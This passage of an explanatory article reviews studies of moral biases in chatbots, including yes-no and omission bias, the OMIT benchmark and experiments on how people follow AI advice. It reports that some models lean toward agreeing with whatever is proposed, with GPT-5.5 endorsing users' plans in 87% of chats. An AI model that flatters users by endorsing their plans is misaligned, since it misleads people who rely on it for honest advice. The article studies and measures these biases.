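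Results can differ even within the Llama 3.1 family. Lee and colleagues gave two of its chatbot versions 218 scenarios, each in two forms that swapped the outcomes of acting and not acting. In 49% of the scenarios, the version with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) chose inaction in both forms. The version with 70 billion parameters did so in 11%. Both had gone through Meta's chatbot training, so this training does not produce a fixed amount of bias.

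These percentages do not measure omission bias alone, because inaction always meant answering "no" in Lee and colleagues' test. Asking only the first and third questions about the roommate would have the same flaw. Lee and colleagues also selected scenarios likely to bring out the bias, so the rates would probably be lower for an ordinary set of dilemmas. The contrast between the two model sizes remains, since both models answered the same questions.

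In their statement on the paper's significance, Cheung and her co-authors claim only "some evidence" that fine-tuning causes the biases. There is good evidence that something in Meta's chatbot training produced or greatly strengthened the biases in Llama 3.1. The same explanation is a reasonable hypothesis for chatbots in general, but the evidence for it comes from a single family of models.

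## Later tests of the biases and advice on using chatbots

The PNAS study found that rewording a question can reverse a chatbot's answer, but it could not identify which part of the wording caused the reversal. In 2026, Huang, a researcher at Princeton University, investigated this in about 1.35 million trials covering 20 dilemmas and ten newer models. Huang tested some models at several levels of reasoning, the working that a model can do before it answers, for a total of 23 configurations.

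### Three ways to be drawn to "no"

A model may answer "no" too often because it favours that verdict, that word or the last option listed. Huang separated these biases by varying the verdict, the word and the position independently. Some prompts asked whether the model approved of an act and others whether it opposed the act, so "no" stood for different verdicts. Writing "no or yes" instead of "yes or no" put "no" first. Huang also replaced both words with arbitrary labels and swapped the labels' meanings between prompts, which removed the effect of the words but not of the verdict. On the resulting scale, −1 means that a model always answers "no", however the question is worded, and 1 means that it always answers "yes".

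Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, scored −0.91. It would usually deny approving of an act and also deny opposing it. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of the score and its position for −0.21. Reversing the printed order reverses the position pull and leaves the word pull alone:

- "yes or no": −0.70 − 0.21 = −0.91
- "no or yes": −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49

Changing the order would therefore remove a little under half of this model's bias. The exact size is uncertain because the study's largest estimates come from incomplete sets of answers.

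OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna appeared almost unbiased on the ordinary test, with a score of −0.08. But with arbitrary labels it had a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, meaning it tended to agree with whatever was proposed. If the parts add up as they do for Sonnet, this was offset on the ordinary test by pulls totalling about −0.50 towards the word "no" and its position. A developer who only compared opposite yes-or-no questions would have missed this tendency to agree.

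The Luna result changed the paper's conclusion. In the first version, Huang found almost no pull towards either verdict in any leading model and attributed the bias to answer order and wording. The bias also seemed to occur mainly in Claude models, since GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models scored close to zero. The November 2026 version covers more models and reports that the pull towards a verdict is largest in some of the newest ones. It still supports the finding by Cheung and her co-authors that wording can change a model's answer. But their "yes-no bias" now looks like the combined effect of several pulls that vary by model. Nobody has measured these pulls separately in the four models Cheung's team tested.

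### When a small gap is misleading

A model can also seem unaffected by wording because the dilemmas were easy for it. Huang describes this with a formula for the probability that a model chooses the cost-benefit (CBR) option:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

θ is the model's leaning on the dilemma, apart from the effect of wording, from −1 (firmly for the rule option) to 1 (firmly for the CBR option). Huang estimated it from numerical ratings, which don't require a "yes" or "no". The question's wording shifts the answer by m, up for one form and down for its opposite. The term s is small when even a slight leaning settles the answer.

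Suppose, for illustration, that m and s are both 0.2. If the model is undecided (θ = 0), it chooses the CBR option 73% of the time with one wording and 27% with the other. If it strongly favours that option (θ = 0.8), the figures are 99% and 95%. The wording has equal force in both cases, but it changes few choices in the second because the model already chooses the CBR option almost every time.

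Three models had small gaps but little else in common. GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still barely moved, so it was robust. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and the fit suggests two large pulls in opposite directions. Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting was so decisive that the data were not enough to determine whether it was robust. The yes-no gaps in the PNAS study call for the same caution, because they depend on how close to undecided each model was on the Reddit conflicts.

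More reasoning generally reduced the large gaps, and it moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, though, the highest reasoning setting nearly removed the position pull but left the word pull in place.

### Answers in the model's own words

Huang also asked models to describe in free text what they would do, then used models from two other families to classify each answer. Both classifiers marked the same 97.5% or so of the 23,035 answers as committing to one course of action, and they never disagreed on which one. The free-text answers also agreed closely with the numerical ratings (a typical correlation of 0.87).

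This is reassuring for ordinary use, since few people end a question about a roommate with "answer yes or no". But the free-text prompt asked the model what it would do, while a user is more likely to ask "Should I stay on the call?", which still proposes one of the options. The experiment shows that open questions get more consistent answers, but not how much a one-sided question biases a long reply.

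Huang held the text of each dilemma fixed, so the study provides little evidence about omission bias, which can be detected only by swapping the outcomes of acting and not acting.

### The OMIT benchmark

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues examined omission bias on a larger scale with OMIT, a set of 218 paired scenarios. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer. A friend will put it down only if the driver says so in the first version, and unless the driver objects in the second. A model that chooses inaction both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, which counts as omission bias in OMIT.

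Lee and colleagues wanted a wider range of moral conflicts than in the PNAS study, so they started with 680 ambiguous scenarios and had an LLM answer them in the role of five kinds of moral philosopher. They kept the scenarios in which at least two of the philosophers consistently favoured opposite outcomes.

Across eight models, the rate of omission bias ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Within each family, the larger model showed less bias. The rate fell to 29.8% in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, and from 27.4% to 16.5% between two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The two Llama models showed the largest drop. This is only a pattern worth checking, because it rests on one pair of models from each of three families. The selection of scenarios also raised the rates. The eight models averaged 30% on the chosen scenarios, but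 about 17% on a random sample from the full pool.

A model that rarely chooses inaction in both versions of a dilemma may still be inconsistent, because choosing action in both is just as inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose action twice in 22.7% of pairs. GPT-4o, one of the models in the PNAS study, chose inaction twice in 6.0% of pairs and action twice in 8.7%. That result is hard to reconcile with a strong omission bias across all kinds of dilemma. OMIT had no human participants, so it can't show whether any of these models is more biased than people.

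The PNAS study had not tested any remedy, so Lee and colleagues also tried four ways of prompting the eight models. The averages were:

| Instruction to the model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, then argue the opposite | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
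| Answer, then imagine the default reversed | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Thinking step by step halved omission bias, but consistency rose by only eight points because the opposite bias grew by almost as much as omission bias fell. The two instructions that made matters worse both had the models give a provisional answer first. Lee and colleagues suspect that the models then produced arguments for an early answer that favored inaction. Stating a principle did not help every model either, as the smaller Llama's rate rose from 49.1% to 89.6%.

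### What the OMIT score measures

Inaction in OMIT always means answering "no", so its score overlaps with yes-no bias. Two more questions about the deer, for which "yes" means inaction, would separate the two biases. One is "Will you leave the deer as it is?", asked while the friend is waiting, and the other is "Will you let your friend go ahead?", asked when the friend is about to act.

The overlap also makes the remedies' results harder to interpret. The prompt that asks the model for a principle tells it not to use the words "yes" and "no" while stating it. Any improvement might come from delaying those words, without any change in the model's omission bias. For the same reason, the scores can't support Lee and colleagues' suggestion that omission bias is more than an artefact of wording.

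Claude Sonnet 4.5 took both tests. It said "no" to Huang's yes-or-no questions almost regardless of their content, but it said "no" to both versions of an OMIT scenario only 17.9% of the time. The tests differed in their scenarios, phrasing and perhaps reasoning settings. Whatever the cause, a bias toward "no" that is very strong in one test and much weaker in another is a poor basis for ranking models.

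### What Cheung and Maier advise

Cheung compared a chatbot to a friend whose advice keeps changing and told 404 Media that "you probably won't want to uncritically take it". She worries that users may not realise that a reply depends on superficial features of their question. She also pointed to research in which people preferred LLM advice to advice from trained ethicists, and said that this preference does not make the LLM advice right.

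Maier also warned Dolan against uncritical reliance on chatbots. He said developers should test for inconsistent answers with methods from cognitive psychology and other fields, because people's ratings of a model's answers are not enough to find biases like these. Huang's results support this recommendation, since even comparing answers to opposite questions did not reveal the bias in GPT-5.6-Luna.

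Users can run a simple version of the test by asking a question both ways in separate chats. Leaving the comparison to the model is risky, given what happened in OMIT when models had to imagine the reversed case themselves. Matching answers don't prove that the advice is good, because a model can be consistently wrong.

### Whether a less biased model is a better adviser

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question whether developers should remove such biases. They argue that mental shortcuts often serve people well, and that a model without them would not be neutral. Correcting a bias means deciding what the model should do instead, which is a moral choice. A self-driving car, for example, is not neutral whether it swerves to save pedestrians or never does.

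Dentella and colleagues cite the PNAS paper in their comment but do not dispute its results. They extend their argument to biases found only in LLMs and give the yes-no bias as an example.

The argument is persuasive for omission bias, because a developer who trained a model to stop treating harmful acts as worse than harmful omissions would be taking a moral side. The OMIT results also show that a model with less omission bias can have more action bias.

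It works less well for the yes-no bias. The best defence would be that wording carries information: someone who asks "Should I stay?" may already be leaning towards staying. But a model that says "no" to both forms of the question uses that information poorly, since it rejects whichever option the user mentions. A developer can make the two answers agree without deciding which answer is right.

### How people rate AI advice

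The research Cheung and Maier had in mind appears to be Dillion and colleagues (2025), *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. Americans in that study rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used the same column in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. Their 187 judges, who included clergy and academics, found GPT-4's answers as useful as the columnist's. Wharton's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, reports that in a second experiment 72% of people who had seen no advice did not want it from an AI. Among people who saw both answers with their sources named, 53% preferred the human one.

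None of this is evidence against the PNAS findings, because the judges saw only one version of each question. High ratings make the problem more serious because a persuasive answer gives the reader less reason to ask again.

People's trust in an AI adviser also depends on which human it is compared with. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that people generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones. They still tended to move their judgments towards the AI's advice.

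### Whether biased advice sways users

When the PNAS paper came out, Maier called this an open question, though there was already some evidence that chatbots can shift moral judgments. In a 2023 experiment by Krügel and colleagues (cited in Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*), people changed their answers to sacrificial dilemmas to match advice that an LLM had written beforehand.

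Their own three studies used everyday choices between self-interest and helping others. People rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI but found the AI's advice equally persuasive. A chatbot that had just given poor, rambling advice was no less persuasive afterwards. Adding good reasons to a recommendation did not make it more persuasive, although absurd reasons could make it less so. An arbitrary "no" may therefore be persuasive too.

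Other experiments have given chatbots a deliberate slant. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people who talked to a chatbot with a rule-based outlook afterwards favoured rules more than a control group did, by about three quarters of a standard deviation. A utilitarian chatbot moved people towards utilitarian views by a similar amount. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of participants reversed their judgment of a trolley problem after reading an LLM's counterargument. No group read counterarguments from a person, so the effect may have little to do with AI.

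Cheung has worked on two studies of what people do after receiving advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. The paper lists her affiliation as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about health, careers or relationships, and two to three weeks later 75.6% of them reported following its advice. So did 59.5% of a control group who had only chatted about hobbies, which suggests that people readily report following advice. Participants followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice.

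The second study measured a decision with money at stake. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, with Cheung as last author, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated the chatbot as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, who wrote about an eighth as much. Yet average donations did not differ significantly:

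| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | £25.80 |
| Another participant | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

The result does not rule out a modest effect: a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the chatbot could have lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by as much as £1, compared with no advice. The experiment also did not test the biases from the PNAS paper. GPT-5.5 had almost no yes-no bias in Huang's first version, and participants worded their own questions, so any effect of wording could have cancelled out across the group. A direct test would randomly assign people to ask one of two opposite forms of a question and compare what they then did.

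The conversations also raise a problem for the PNAS study's method, which relied on isolated questions. When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it suggested an average of £36.70 when it named a sum, almost the same as the human advisers' average. It also endorsed what the person was planning in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. Maier, Cheung and their co-authors conclude that a model's answers to isolated questions may not carry over to the advice it gives in conversation. The biases found in the PNAS study may therefore be weaker, stronger or different when a user talks a problem through.
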